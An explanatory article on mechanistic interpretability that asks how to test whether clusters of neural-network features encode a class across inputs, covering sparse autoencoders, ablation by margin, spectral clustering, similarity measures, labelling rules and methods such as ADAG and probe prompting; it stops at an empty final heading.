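# Testing whether clusters of neural-network features encode a class across inputs

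## What the test asks

Cluster ablation is a method for finding out what the parts of a trained neural network do. Researchers group the network's internal features, label each group with the output class it seems to support, and delete one group at a time to see what the network can no longer do. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, and researchers use it on both image classifiers and language models.

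*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with four clusters that sorts small photographs into ten classes, including ship, cat and truck. When cluster 1 is switched off, accuracy on trucks collapses. When the other three are switched off, the network still gets trucks right. These results suggest that cluster 1 encodes the class "truck", but accuracy is an average over many photographs. Unless it falls to zero, it doesn't show whether switching off the cluster harms the recognition of trucks in general or only of some trucks, such as red ones seen from the side. Even a fall to zero would cover only the photographs tested.

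### The terms

A network of this kind passes each photograph through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights, set during training, to turn one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. We write $s_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on input $x$.

A *feature* is a unit of internal representation: a neuron, a convolutional channel (one filter's responses across the whole image), or a direction in the space of a layer's activations. For example, a channel that responds to wheels is a feature. The word has no settled formal definition, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Much recent work looks for directions instead of neurons because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

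The usual tool for finding such directions is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, with $h$ here for the layer's activations,

$$z = \sigma(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

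The number $z_i$ measures how active feature $i$ is, and row $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Most of the $z_i$ are zero on any given input. On a photograph of a truck, an SAE with thousands of directions might use thirty, including one for wheels and one for a flat cargo bed. The sum $\hat{h}$ only approximates $h$, so any part of $h$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct is missing from every cluster built from its features.

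A *feature cluster* is a set of features grouped by a stated measure of similarity, such as all channels whose activations rise and fall together across images. *Class attribution* is a score for how much a feature or cluster contributes to the network's output for one class. In a layer that feeds the class scores directly, a feature's attribution is its activation times its weight to the class, and a cluster's attribution is the sum of its members' attributions. For example, a wheel feature with an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 1.5 to the truck score contributes 3.0. The cluster's *class label* is the class with the highest attribution under a stated rule. Deeper inside a network, contributions do not simply add up, so the choice of rule matters more.

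*Ablation* means removing a cluster's contribution during a forward pass, by setting it to zero or replacing it with another value. For example, an experimenter might set every channel of cluster 1 to zero while the network processes a photograph. For a single SAE feature, Liu and Deng write the operation as $\text{do}(z_i = 0)$. They subtract $z_i$ times the feature's decoder row from the layer's activations once, then let the later layers run as usual. They change nothing else, so any downstream change comes from removing the feature.

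The *margin* measures that change better than accuracy does. It is the output score of the correct class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} s_c(x).$$

The margin $m(x)$ of a photograph $x$ is the score for its correct class minus the highest score for any other class. If a truck photograph scores 7.1 for truck and 5.9 for car, the next highest class, its margin is 1.2. A positive margin means the network classifies the photograph correctly. The effect of ablating cluster $C$ on one photograph is the fall in its margin, $\Delta_C(x) = m(x) - m_{-C}(x)$, where $m_{-C}$ is the margin with the cluster removed.

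The *discovery set* is the set of examples researchers use to find or label a cluster, such as the hundred truck photographs whose attributions they averaged. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "concept dataset."

A *circuit* is a subnetwork claimed to carry out one behaviour. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), circuit analysis looks for the minimal such subnetwork. A truck circuit might run from wheel and edge channels in early layers through a vehicle-body channel to the truck score. A cluster is looser, because features can be similar without being connected.

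Golechha and colleagues call a cluster *necessary* for a class if performance on the class collapses when the cluster is switched off, and *sufficient* if performance survives when only that cluster stays on. Both terms describe a class as a whole, so they don't identify which individual members, such as which trucks in a truck class, are affected.

### Two hypotheses about the truck cluster

One hypothesis is that cluster 1 is a class-wide mechanism that the network uses to recognise trucks, old and new, from most angles and in most colours. The rival hypothesis is that the cluster matters only for particular examples, and that it was labelled "truck" only because of which examples were averaged. Anani and colleagues raise the same doubt about circuits, which may capture a concept or merely artefacts of the dataset used to define them.

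A cluster can get a class label by accident, because the label depends on its average attribution. Suppose the discovery set holds a hundred trucks. A cluster that adds 2 to the truck score of each has an average attribution of 2. A cluster that adds 40 to the score of five trucks and nothing to the other ninety-five has the same average, so it gets the same label. In the extreme case, those five are training images that the network has memorised.

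If the cluster is a class-wide mechanism, ablating it should lower the margin on most trucks, and by about as much on trucks outside the discovery set as on those inside it. If the cluster serves particular examples, ablation should lower the margin steeply on a few photographs and barely change it on the rest. The margin should also fall little on new trucks, except those that resemble the few photographs.

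Accuracy can hide whether an ablation affects every image in a class or only some of them. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 truck photographs correctly before the ablation and 760 after it. The margin might have fallen by 2 on every photograph, and 190 of the 950 had margins below 2. Or it might have fallen by 10 on those 190 and not at all on the others. Accuracy drops by 19 points either way. Accuracy can also miss a class-wide effect, since a fall of 2 changes no answers if every truck had a margin of 3. The test therefore requires the margin on each image and the whole distribution of falls.

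A *class-wide effect*, as the term is used here, is an effect on most inputs of the class, including inputs outside the discovery set. An *example-specific effect* is confined to a few particular inputs. Some effects are neither. If the class is trucks, a cluster for fire engines would pass a test on new fire engines, so it has not merely stored a few pictures, but it would do nothing for most trucks. An accurate write-up would relabel it as a fire-engine cluster.

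### What "independent of input" can mean

People who claim that a cluster encodes a class often add that it does so "independently of the input". That phrase can mean at least three different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

If the claim is that the effect is class-wide, the test keeps the cluster fixed and varies the input. For cluster 1, this means running many truck images through the network and computing $\Delta_C(x)$ for each.

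The claim may instead be that researchers would have found the same cluster whichever examples they had used. Anani and colleagues treat a discovery method as a function $A$ from a dataset to a choice of components. If $D$ and $D'$ are two samples of trucks, we can test the claim by comparing $A(D)$ with $A(D')$. One measure of their similarity is the number of features the two results share, divided by the number that appear in either. For circuits, the results are often not very similar, because small changes to the discovery examples can change what the method returns.

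Stability of this kind and a class-wide effect can each occur without the other. Two samples of trucks might yield two different clusters, and removing either one might impair recognition of nearly all trucks, because the network has more than one way to reach the answer. A method might also return the same cluster every time although the cluster matters for only a handful of images. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to group neurons using only the connection weights. Changing the examples cannot change such a grouping, so its stability is not evidence of what the groups do.

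The remaining claim is that one can read the cluster's role from the weights without running any data through the network. This is attractive because the result would not depend on particular inputs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an intervention on one input showing that a language model's feature for Polish surnames is important for activating a later feature. The intervention doesn't show whether English surnames would activate the later feature just as well, or whether the surname feature is active on some other input where the later feature is not. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general figure but loses what mattered on each.

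Their remedy is to replace part of the network with a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active stand-in trained to imitate one block of neurons. Between two transcoder features in different layers, the direct contribution of the earlier feature $i$ to the later feature $j$ is then a product:

$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{\left(f^{\,i}_{\text{dec}} \cdot f^{\,j}_{\text{enc}}\right)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

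Here $f^{\,i}_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the earlier feature writes, and $f^{\,j}_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that the later feature responds to. The second factor is the same for every input, but it describes the stand-in, so it describes the original network only as well as the stand-in imitates it.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid the stand-in by changing the network. They use layers that multiply two linear functions of the input together, with no other nonlinearity. For such a layer the score of a class takes the exact form

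$$\sum_i \lambda_i \,(v_i^{\top} x)^2,$$

where $x$ is the input to the layer and the patterns $v_i$ and their strengths $\lambda_i$ follow from the weights alone. In an image classifier one can draw the patterns for a given class as pictures before showing the network any image. The catch is that the network must have been built from such layers in the first place.

Even knowing the weights exactly doesn't settle the truck question, because both formulas include a factor that depends on the input. How often a feature is active has to be measured on data. A feature with a large fixed weight to the truck score that is active on only one truck in a thousand is connected to the class but plays almost no part in recognising it.

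### A cluster that only pushes

Suppose a cluster adds 2 to the truck score on every image, whether it shows a truck, a cat or a blank grey square. Deleting the cluster lowers every truck's margin by 2, so the effect is class-wide, and the network misclassifies the photograph whose margin falls from 1.2 to −0.8. The cluster would probably be found using any sample of trucks, and its push towards "truck" would be visible in the weights. Yet it does not distinguish trucks from anything else. "Independent of input" describes this cluster better than any of the others, which is a good reason to specify the intended sense when using the phrase.

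Liu and Deng distinguish between how an SAE feature reads from a layer and how it writes to it. The feature reads through its encoder column, which determines when it becomes active, and writes through its decoder row. If a cluster only pushes towards "truck", it writes in that direction without reading anything about trucks. Sharkey and colleagues similarly say that a description of any component can cover what activates it or what happens afterwards, and preferably covers both. An attribution score for a class covers only what happens afterwards.

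To catch the pusher one has to look at images of other classes. On a photograph of a cat, deleting it lowers the truck score by the same 2. A cluster that recognises trucks would have contributed almost nothing to that score, so its removal would barely change it. In symbols, the quantity to check is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_{\text{truck}}(C,x) \mid x \text{ is a truck}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[a_{\text{truck}}(C,x) \mid x \text{ is not a truck}\right],$$

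where $a_{\text{truck}}(C,x)$ is the cluster's attribution for "truck" on image $x$. The difference is zero for the pusher and large for a recogniser. There is a second giveaway: replace the pusher's activity with its average value instead of zero, and the damage disappears, because the average contains the whole push.

Some groups of units in real networks come close to changing the output by the same amount for every input. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) describes a network that controls a robot's actions, in which removing a group of units shifted the output in the same direction for every image. The size of the shift may have varied, so those groups may still have responded to something in the image, but a test that used images of only one class could not have shown whether they did.

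### The order of the steps

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. In the cluster test, validation takes up most of the work:

1. Group the features into clusters by a stated measure of similarity.
2. Label each cluster with a class, by a stated rule, on the discovery set.
3. Ablate one cluster and record the change in margin on every image, those of other classes included.
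4. Ablate matched random controls and compare.
5. Repeat the ablation and the comparison on new inputs.

Automated tools already cover the early steps. *ADAG* (2026), a system for language models, clusters neurons, writes a description of each cluster and sets the cluster's activations to zero to see how the output probabilities change. It does this one prompt at a time, so a match between a cluster's description and its effect is shown only for that prompt.

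A *matched random control* ablates randomly chosen features that match the cluster under test in number, layer and, where possible, activity. Removing any forty channels from a layer does some harm, so without the control we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy on trucks is specific to the cluster. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes random ablation of equal size as recommended and common practice. To support a claim about a class, the comparison must be made for each class separately. Hod and colleagues compute the drop in accuracy for each label's images, which shows whether ablating a cluster harms trucks and cats equally.

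The order matters because each step can bias the next. If researchers use the same photographs to form the cluster, label it and measure the damage, a cluster that fits a few of them will look good at every stage. Hod and colleagues measure damage on a test set they did not use to form their activation-based clusters. The final step has two versions. The first ablates the existing cluster 1 on new trucks to test for a class-wide effect. The second repeats the grouping and labelling on new trucks to see whether cluster 1 reappears. Anani and colleagues run both and regard rediscovery as the stronger test, though a cluster could pass either one and fail the other.

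## How features are grouped into clusters

The features in a cluster depend mostly on how the researcher measures similarity. For example, one channel might respond to cargo beds and another to road surfaces. They are similar if the measure is whether they are active on the same photographs, because trucks are usually on roads. They are less similar if the measure is whether they raise the same class scores, because a road is as good a sign of a car as of a truck. Ablating "the truck cluster" would therefore remove the road channel under the first measure but not the second.

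### Measures of similarity

The simplest measure is the connection weight. Two neurons in neighbouring layers are close if a strong weight joins them.

Every other common measure needs inputs. One is correlated activation. Let $h_i(x_k)$ be the activation of unit $i$ on input $x_k$, and $\bar h_i$ its average over $K$ inputs. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, use the absolute covariance,

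$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\big)\right|.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$ turns this into an absolute correlation, which stops a few highly variable units from dominating.

Because SAE features are rarely active, one can measure the similarity of two features by their co-activation, which is the number of inputs on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. If a cargo-bed feature is active on 80 photographs, a wheel feature on 200, and both on 70, their similarity is 70/210, or one third.

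Other measures compare gradients. A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Two units have similar input gradients if changing the same pixels would move both of them. Two units have similar output gradients if a small increase in either would change the class scores in the same way:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{c}\frac{\partial s_c(x_k)}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial s_c(x_k)}{\partial h_j}\right|.$$

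Suppose that on every photograph the cargo-bed channel raises only the truck score, and the road channel raises the truck and car scores equally. Their normalised similarity is then about 0.71. Because the measure takes an absolute value, a channel that raises the truck score and a channel that lowers it get a similarity of 1, so they can land in the same cluster although they have opposite effects.

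### Spectral clustering, step by step

Once every pair of features has a similarity score, an algorithm, often spectral clustering, divides the features into groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) applied spectral clustering to connection weights to test whether trained networks divide into groups of neurons with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups.

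The method first turns the network into a weighted graph. Each neuron is a node, and an edge joins each pair of connected neurons in adjacent layers. The edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection between them. In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels, and the edge weight is the sum of the absolute values in the slice of the filter that connects them. Two neurons in the same layer have no edge between them, so they end up in the same cluster only if they connect strongly to the same neighbours.

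In a small example graph, one early channel responds to wheels and another to fur, and one later channel responds to vehicles and another to animals. The wheel–vehicle and fur–animal edges have weight 5, and the wheel–animal and fur–vehicle edges have weight 1.

The next step is to define a good division. Let $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ be the total weight of the edges that leave group $X_i$. Let $\text{vol}(X_i)$ be the sum, over the neurons in the group, of the weights of all their edges. The normalised cut, or n-cut, is

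$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Grouping wheel with vehicle and fur with animal cuts two edges of weight 1. Each group has a volume of 12, so the n-cut is 2/12 + 2/12, or 0.33. Grouping wheel with animal and fur with vehicle gives an n-cut of 10/12 + 10/12, or 1.67. Without the division by volume, the smallest cut would often separate a single weakly connected neuron from the rest.

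Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is intractable for a large network, so the algorithm solves an easier version. Let $A$ be the matrix of edge weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix holding each neuron's total edge weight. The algorithm computes the $k$ eigenvectors of $D^{-1}(D-A)$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers. In the small graph, the first eigenvector is 1 for all four channels, and the second is +1 for wheel and vehicle and −1 for fur and animal.

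The last step treats each neuron's $k$ numbers as the coordinates of a point and groups nearby points with $k$-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves each centre to the average of its points. In the example, this produces the wheel–vehicle group and the fur–animal group.

### Trained weights against shuffled weights

Spectral clustering returns $k$ groups whether or not the network has any structure, and uneven weights alone lower the n-cut. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network, and repeated this 50 times per network, or 100 times for large ones. They used twelve clusters.

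Their fully connected networks, trained on MNIST handwritten digits and pruned until 90% of the weights were zero, had an average n-cut of 8.88, against 9.18 for the shuffles. Each of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. The result depended heavily on how the network was trained. With a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the networks had an n-cut of 10.06, against 2.72 for their shuffles, so training had made them far less clusterable than chance. Small convolutional networks trained on the same digits and pruned were not more clusterable than their shuffles either.

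Six large networks trained on ImageNet photographs all scored slightly lower than shuffled versions of themselves. VGG-16 scored 7.80, and its shuffled versions scored 8.21. Dividing by twelve gives roughly the share of a cluster's connection weight that leads out of the cluster: 65% in the trained network and 68% in the shuffled ones. The structure is real, but most of a cluster's connections lead out of it, so ablating the cluster will also disturb a good deal outside it.

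Networks that memorise individual examples can also be clusterable, so clusterability does not show that a network has learned class-wide mechanisms. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which can only be learned by memorising each image. All ten networks trained without dropout (a technique that switches off random neurons during training) memorised the set, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Networks trained on 60,000 such images, too many for them to memorise, were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

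Some evidence also goes against the idea that weight clusters correspond to kinds of input. The researchers expected different regions of a network to handle different kinds of image, so they trained networks on a mixture of five classes of vertical-line pictures and five classes of digits. If each kind had its own region, the n-cut should have been lower than for networks trained on either kind alone. It was 8.26, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

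A task with separable parts did help. When each image held two different digits and the label was the last digit of their sum, all five pruned networks did better than their shuffled versions. When both halves showed the same digit, three of five did. The line pictures are too artificial to support a conclusion alone, but together these results suggest to me that weight clusters correspond more to steps of a computation than to classes.

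### Upstream and downstream clusters

Lange and colleagues tested directly whether the choice of similarity measure matters. They compared four measures, each with and without normalisation, for a total of eight. Activation covariance and input gradients are what they call upstream measures, which depend on what drives a unit. The other two are downstream measures, which depend on what the unit affects. One uses output gradients, and the other uses second derivatives of the loss (the error that training minimises), which show whether one unit's effect on the error depends on another unit's activation.

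Researchers trained 270 small networks on MNIST, discarded the 21 with accuracy below 80%, and clustered the units in each hidden layer of the rest. They searched for the division with the highest modularity score, which is the similarity inside clusters minus the amount expected by chance, without fixing the number of clusters in advance.

The researchers had predicted that all eight measures would give much the same clusters. The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. This split was already present in 500 untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly. Each comparison used the same layer, weights and test images, so the disagreement must come from the measures. Its size may not carry over to larger networks, because these were small and the task was easy.

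This matters because a class label describes the network's output. Suppose two channels are active on the same truck photographs, and one adds 3 to the truck score while the other adds 3 to the car score. An upstream measure groups them together. If car is the closest rival on those photographs, ablating the pair doesn't change the margin between the truck and car scores, so the experimenter concludes that the cluster does nothing for trucks, even though ablating the first channel alone would lower the margin by 3.

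Downstream clusters have the opposite risk. If ten features are each active on a different memorised truck, and each raises the truck score, their output gradients match. A downstream measure can then group them into one cluster that is easy to label "truck". The cluster would look like a mechanism for the class, but it would only be a collection of ten separately memorised examples.

They also found that dropout raised modularity more than any other training setting, apparently by making units within a cluster near-copies of each other. This is a reason to ablate whole clusters, because if several units carry the same information, removing one may change nothing, and only removing the group shows what the network used that information for.

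### ADAG: grouping by both input and output

*ADAG*, published in April 2026 by researchers at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, combines an upstream and a downstream measure. The researchers tried it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open language model, with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Each feature in ADAG is a single neuron. For each prompt, the system takes the five next tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model scores highest. It keeps a neuron only if the neuron's total attribution to those tokens exceeds 0.5% of the sum of their scores.

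Each surviving neuron $f$ gets an attribution profile, made of two lists of numbers:

$$\text{Attr}_t(f,x)=x_t\cdot\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_t},\qquad \text{Contrib}_j(f,x)=f(x)\,\frac{\partial s_j(x)}{\partial f}.$$

The first list records how much each token $x_t$ of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation, and the second records how much the neuron contributes to the score $s_j$ of each candidate next token. A neuron that links Dallas to its state might have a large input entry for "Dallas" and large output entries for "Texas" and "Austin". Earlier work usually described a neuron by the words around the point where it was most active. The researchers found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers, so they trace influence across the whole prompt.

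To compare two neurons on one prompt, the system computes the cosine similarity of their input lists, $a$, and of their output lists, $b$. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$. If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5. So two neurons count as similar only if they respond to the same words and promote the same answers. Neurons with opposite effects on the answer get a similarity of zero, which avoids the problem with absolute values.

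The system then averages the similarity of two neurons over the prompts on which both survived the attribution cut. If they survived together on only one prompt, their similarity depends on that prompt alone, and if they never survived together, it is zero. This rule would correctly keep the neurons for the ten memorised trucks apart, but it would also separate two neurons that are used for different members of one class and never survive on the same prompt.

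Spectral clustering of these similarities produces groups that the researchers call supernodes. They compared their method with simpler ones on the capitals questions, using 16 and 64 clusters. With $k$-means applied directly to the profiles, 14.4% of neuron pairs within a cluster had completely opposite effects on the output at 16 clusters, and 10.3% did at 64. With the harmonic mean and a normalised Laplacian, the matrix used in spectral clustering, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%, and the clusters were much more even in size.

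The clusters were not sharply separated. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when features sit much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The score was 0.07 at 16 clusters and 0.19 at 64. A different variant reached 0.27 at 64, but its clusters were very uneven and 5.2% of pairs were opposed. At values this low, many neurons could plausibly have gone into a neighbouring cluster.

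### Written descriptions and their scores

*ADAG* next describes each supernode's average profile. For the input side, one language model receives the prompts with the influential tokens highlighted and generates a description. A second model receives the description and the plain prompts, and predicts each token's influence. The description's score is the Pearson correlation $r$ between the predicted and actual values. *ADAG* describes and scores the output side in a similar way, and keeps the best-scoring description for each side. Another model condenses the two descriptions into a short label such as "Dallas Texas".

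The researchers tested this on eight supernodes assembled by hand. On the input side, a human expert's descriptions averaged 0.779 and the machine-generated ones 0.774. On the output side, the expert's averaged 0.648 and the machine-generated ones 0.812. The system had an advantage because it generated 20 descriptions and kept the best. The scores also come from the same prompts that the describing model was given, so a description that fits only those prompts can score well.

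A high score means that the words predict the profile, but it does not necessarily mean that they predict what happens when the cluster is removed. The ablation results on this were mixed. Zeroing either of two clusters had effects that fit its label. On the Dallas question, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% before ablation. Zeroing the cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%, and on a question whose answer is Sacramento it made "California" the top answer. Zeroing "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7%.

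The labels were less accurate on a prompt that sometimes draws harmful medical advice from the model. Without intervention, 28% of answers were harmful. Zeroing "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as its label suggests. But zeroing "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56% and zeroing "medication safety deflection" lowered it to zero, the opposite of what those labels suggest.

### Probe prompting: grouping by fixed rules

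In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, first posted in November 2025, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features without computing a numerical similarity between pairs. They start with one prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and have a language model write four or five variations, called probes. They then record where in each probe a feature is most active. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder trained on the small language model Gemma-2-2B. In this type of transcoder, a feature can write to several later layers.

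Fixed thresholds on these records determine which of four roles each feature gets. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of probes is a detector for that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on words like "is" or "the" just before a particular content word is a promoter of that word. A feature with diffuse activity marks a relationship, and most of the rest respond to a family of related words. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

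Variations are used because a single prompt can give a misleading picture of what a feature does. One feature peaked on "is" in the original sentence and looked like a detector for that verb. Across the probes, it peaked on whichever word came just before "capital" ("is", "the" or "as"), so its label under the rules is "Say (capital)".

For the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. To test the supernodes, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features tied to one state, amplified those tied to another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% when they used random features matched in number and layer. For each pair, they searched for a suitable strength and kept the best of seven combinations of supernodes. For the random features, they ran the same search over strength and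 kept the best of three draws. With all the supernodes at the default strength, the success rate was 31.5%.

The gap is large enough to remain despite those choices, but it concerns steering, where much of the effect comes from amplification. It does not show that the network needs these clusters. In three of the four subject areas tested, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. The paper also does not compare its grouping with any other clustering method.

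Because the rules use only where features are active, the upstream problem returns. Amplifying the state and capital supernodes together at the default strength succeeded for 43.6% of pairs, and adding the city supernodes lowered that to 31.5%. In a set of questions about company founders, the aim was to switch the answer from the founder of the company behind Windows to the founder of Oculus. Amplifying the "company" features raised the probability of "Rift", the name of an Oculus product, to about 55%, while the founder's first name stayed near zero. The features responded to the company but promoted the name of its product in the output.

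### Data and the number of clusters

| Method | Basis of similarity | Data needed to form clusters | Number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filan and colleagues | Connection weights | None | Set by hand, usually 12 |
| Lange and colleagues, upstream | Activations or input gradients | Images | Found by the search, rarely above 6 per layer |
| Lange and colleagues, downstream | Effects on outputs or loss | Images, with correct labels for the loss | Found by the search, rarely above 6 per layer |
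| *ADAG* | Input and output profiles | A set of prompts | Set by hand: 64 for capitals, 20 for medical advice |
| Birardi and Paulo | Role and name from peak activity | One prompt and 4–5 probes | Follows from the rules |

The number of clusters, $k$, can decide the result. Filan and colleagues repeated their shuffling test on 40 pruned networks with different values of $k$. No network beat all its shuffles with two clusters, but 37 did with four and all 40 did with seven. Birardi and Paulo ran several standard algorithms on the measurements behind their four roles, and the best number of groups was 8, 10 or 13, depending on the criterion. The four roles are a coarser version of those groups, and the data don't determine that there should be four.

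For the truck question, too few clusters would group truck features with car and ship features, and ablating that cluster would damage all three classes. Too many might split the truck features into separate clusters for fire engines, pickups and lorries. Each cluster would look specific to a few examples, although together they serve the whole class. A claim that a cluster is or isn't class-wide should therefore hold over a range of $k$.

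Methods that need data can also produce clusters that reflect peculiarities of the discovery set. Suppose a cargo-bed feature is active on all 100 discovery trucks, 60 of which are red. A red-paint feature is active on those 60, so the two features have a co-activation of 0.6, and a rule that joins features above 0.5 puts red paint in the truck cluster. If only 10 of the trucks had been red, the co-activation would have been 0.1 and the rule would have left the paint feature out. The number of red trucks in the discovery set therefore affects which features the experimenter ablates as the truck cluster.

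The language-model methods face the same difficulty. Birardi and Paulo use one city for each state, so their "Texas" supernode comes from a prompt about Dallas, and a prompt about Houston might have produced a different supernode. In *ADAG*, a cluster with a label like "Iowa Cedar Rapids" could represent Iowa or just the name of one city, and telling which would require prompts about other Iowan cities.

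Clustering by weights avoids this problem, but the training set still shaped the weights, and the networks that memorised random images had clusters too.

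## How a cluster gets its class label

A rule that labels each cluster with its highest-scoring class always assigns a class, even when the cluster is only weakly related to all of them. The common rules also measure different things, so the same cluster can be labeled "truck" by one and "car" by another.

### Four labelling rules

The simplest rule uses mean activation by class. Let $h_i(x)$ be the activation of feature $i$ on image $x$, and $X_c$ the discovery images of class $c$. The feature's mean for the class is

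$$\mu_i^{c}=\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c}h_i(x).$$

Summing over the features in a cluster gives the cluster's mean for each class, and the class with the highest mean becomes the label.

The class selectivity index compares a feature's highest class mean, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average over all the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, took the idea from neuroscience:

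$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}.$$

A channel with a mean of 3 on trucks and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, when the mean is the same for every class, to 1, when the channel is active for only one class. A channel can have a high index even if it responds equally strongly to two classes. In a network with ten classes, a channel with a mean of 3 on both trucks and cars and 0 on the other eight has an index of 0.8.

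Mean activation and selectivity are upstream measures, which describe only what excites a cluster. A third rule, gradient times activation, is a downstream measure:

$$a_c(C,x)=\sum_{i\in C}h_i(x)\,\frac{\partial s_c(x)}{\partial h_i}.$$

Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how much the score would fall if the feature were set to zero. *ADAG* scores single neurons this way. Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image behind a prediction, uses a version for convolutional channels. It averages the gradient over all positions in the image and multiplies the channel's activations by that average, as Flovik (2025) describes in *SALVE*.

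The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same as the feature's activation falls to zero. Suppose the truck score rises by 4 as a wheel feature's activation goes from 0 to 1, and then levels off. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero, so the feature's attribution is zero, but ablating the feature would lower the truck score by 4.

The fourth rule, direct contribution to a class score, avoids this problem in the last layer before the scores. There each score is a weighted sum, so an SAE feature with activation $z_i$ and decoder row $d_i$ adds exactly

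$$z_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot w_c)$$

to the score of class $c$, where $w_c$ holds the weights into that score. Gradient times activation gives the same number in this layer. For earlier layers, researchers can compute a direct contribution if the network has skip connections, which carry activations past the layers in between. The result leaves out every effect that does pass through those layers.

The last two rules describe how a cluster affects the network's output on images where it is active. Suppose a road feature is most active on trucks but raises the car score most. It is a truck feature by mean activation and a car feature by contribution. Ablation also measures a cluster's effect on the output, so the contribution label is the better guide to which class ablation will harm.

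### A label that changes with the image

Even under one rule, a cluster's label can depend on the photograph. Suppose a cluster has two features, one for wheels and one for painted steel panels. Their gradients are 0.8 and 0.5 for the truck class, and 0.1 and 0.9 for the ship class. One photograph shows a truck on a motorway, and another shows one parked on a quay.

| Photograph | Activations (wheels, steel) | Truck attribution | Ship attribution | Label |
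|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 2, 1 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.1 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 | Truck |
| Quay | 0.5, 3 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.9 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.75 | Ship |
| Average | 1.25, 2 | 2.0 | 1.925 | Truck |

Truck has the highest average, by 0.075, so this is labelled a truck cluster. Suppose ship is the closest rival on both photographs and the gradients stay constant as the cluster's activations are reduced to zero. Ablating the cluster then lowers the motorway truck's margin by 1.0, as the label suggests, but raises the quay truck's margin by 0.85, which means the cluster makes the quay truck harder to recognise.

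The label also depends on the mix of photographs in the discovery set. The cluster is labelled "truck" if more than about 46% of them show motorways, and "ship" if fewer do. Real gradients usually vary between images too, in which case the average depends on whether gradients and activations rise together.

A write-up can guard against this by reporting the label with the gap to the second-placed class and the share of individual images on which the cluster would get the same label. Here they are 0.075 and 50%. A cluster that pushes every truck image towards "truck" would have a share near 100%.

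### The dispute over selectivity

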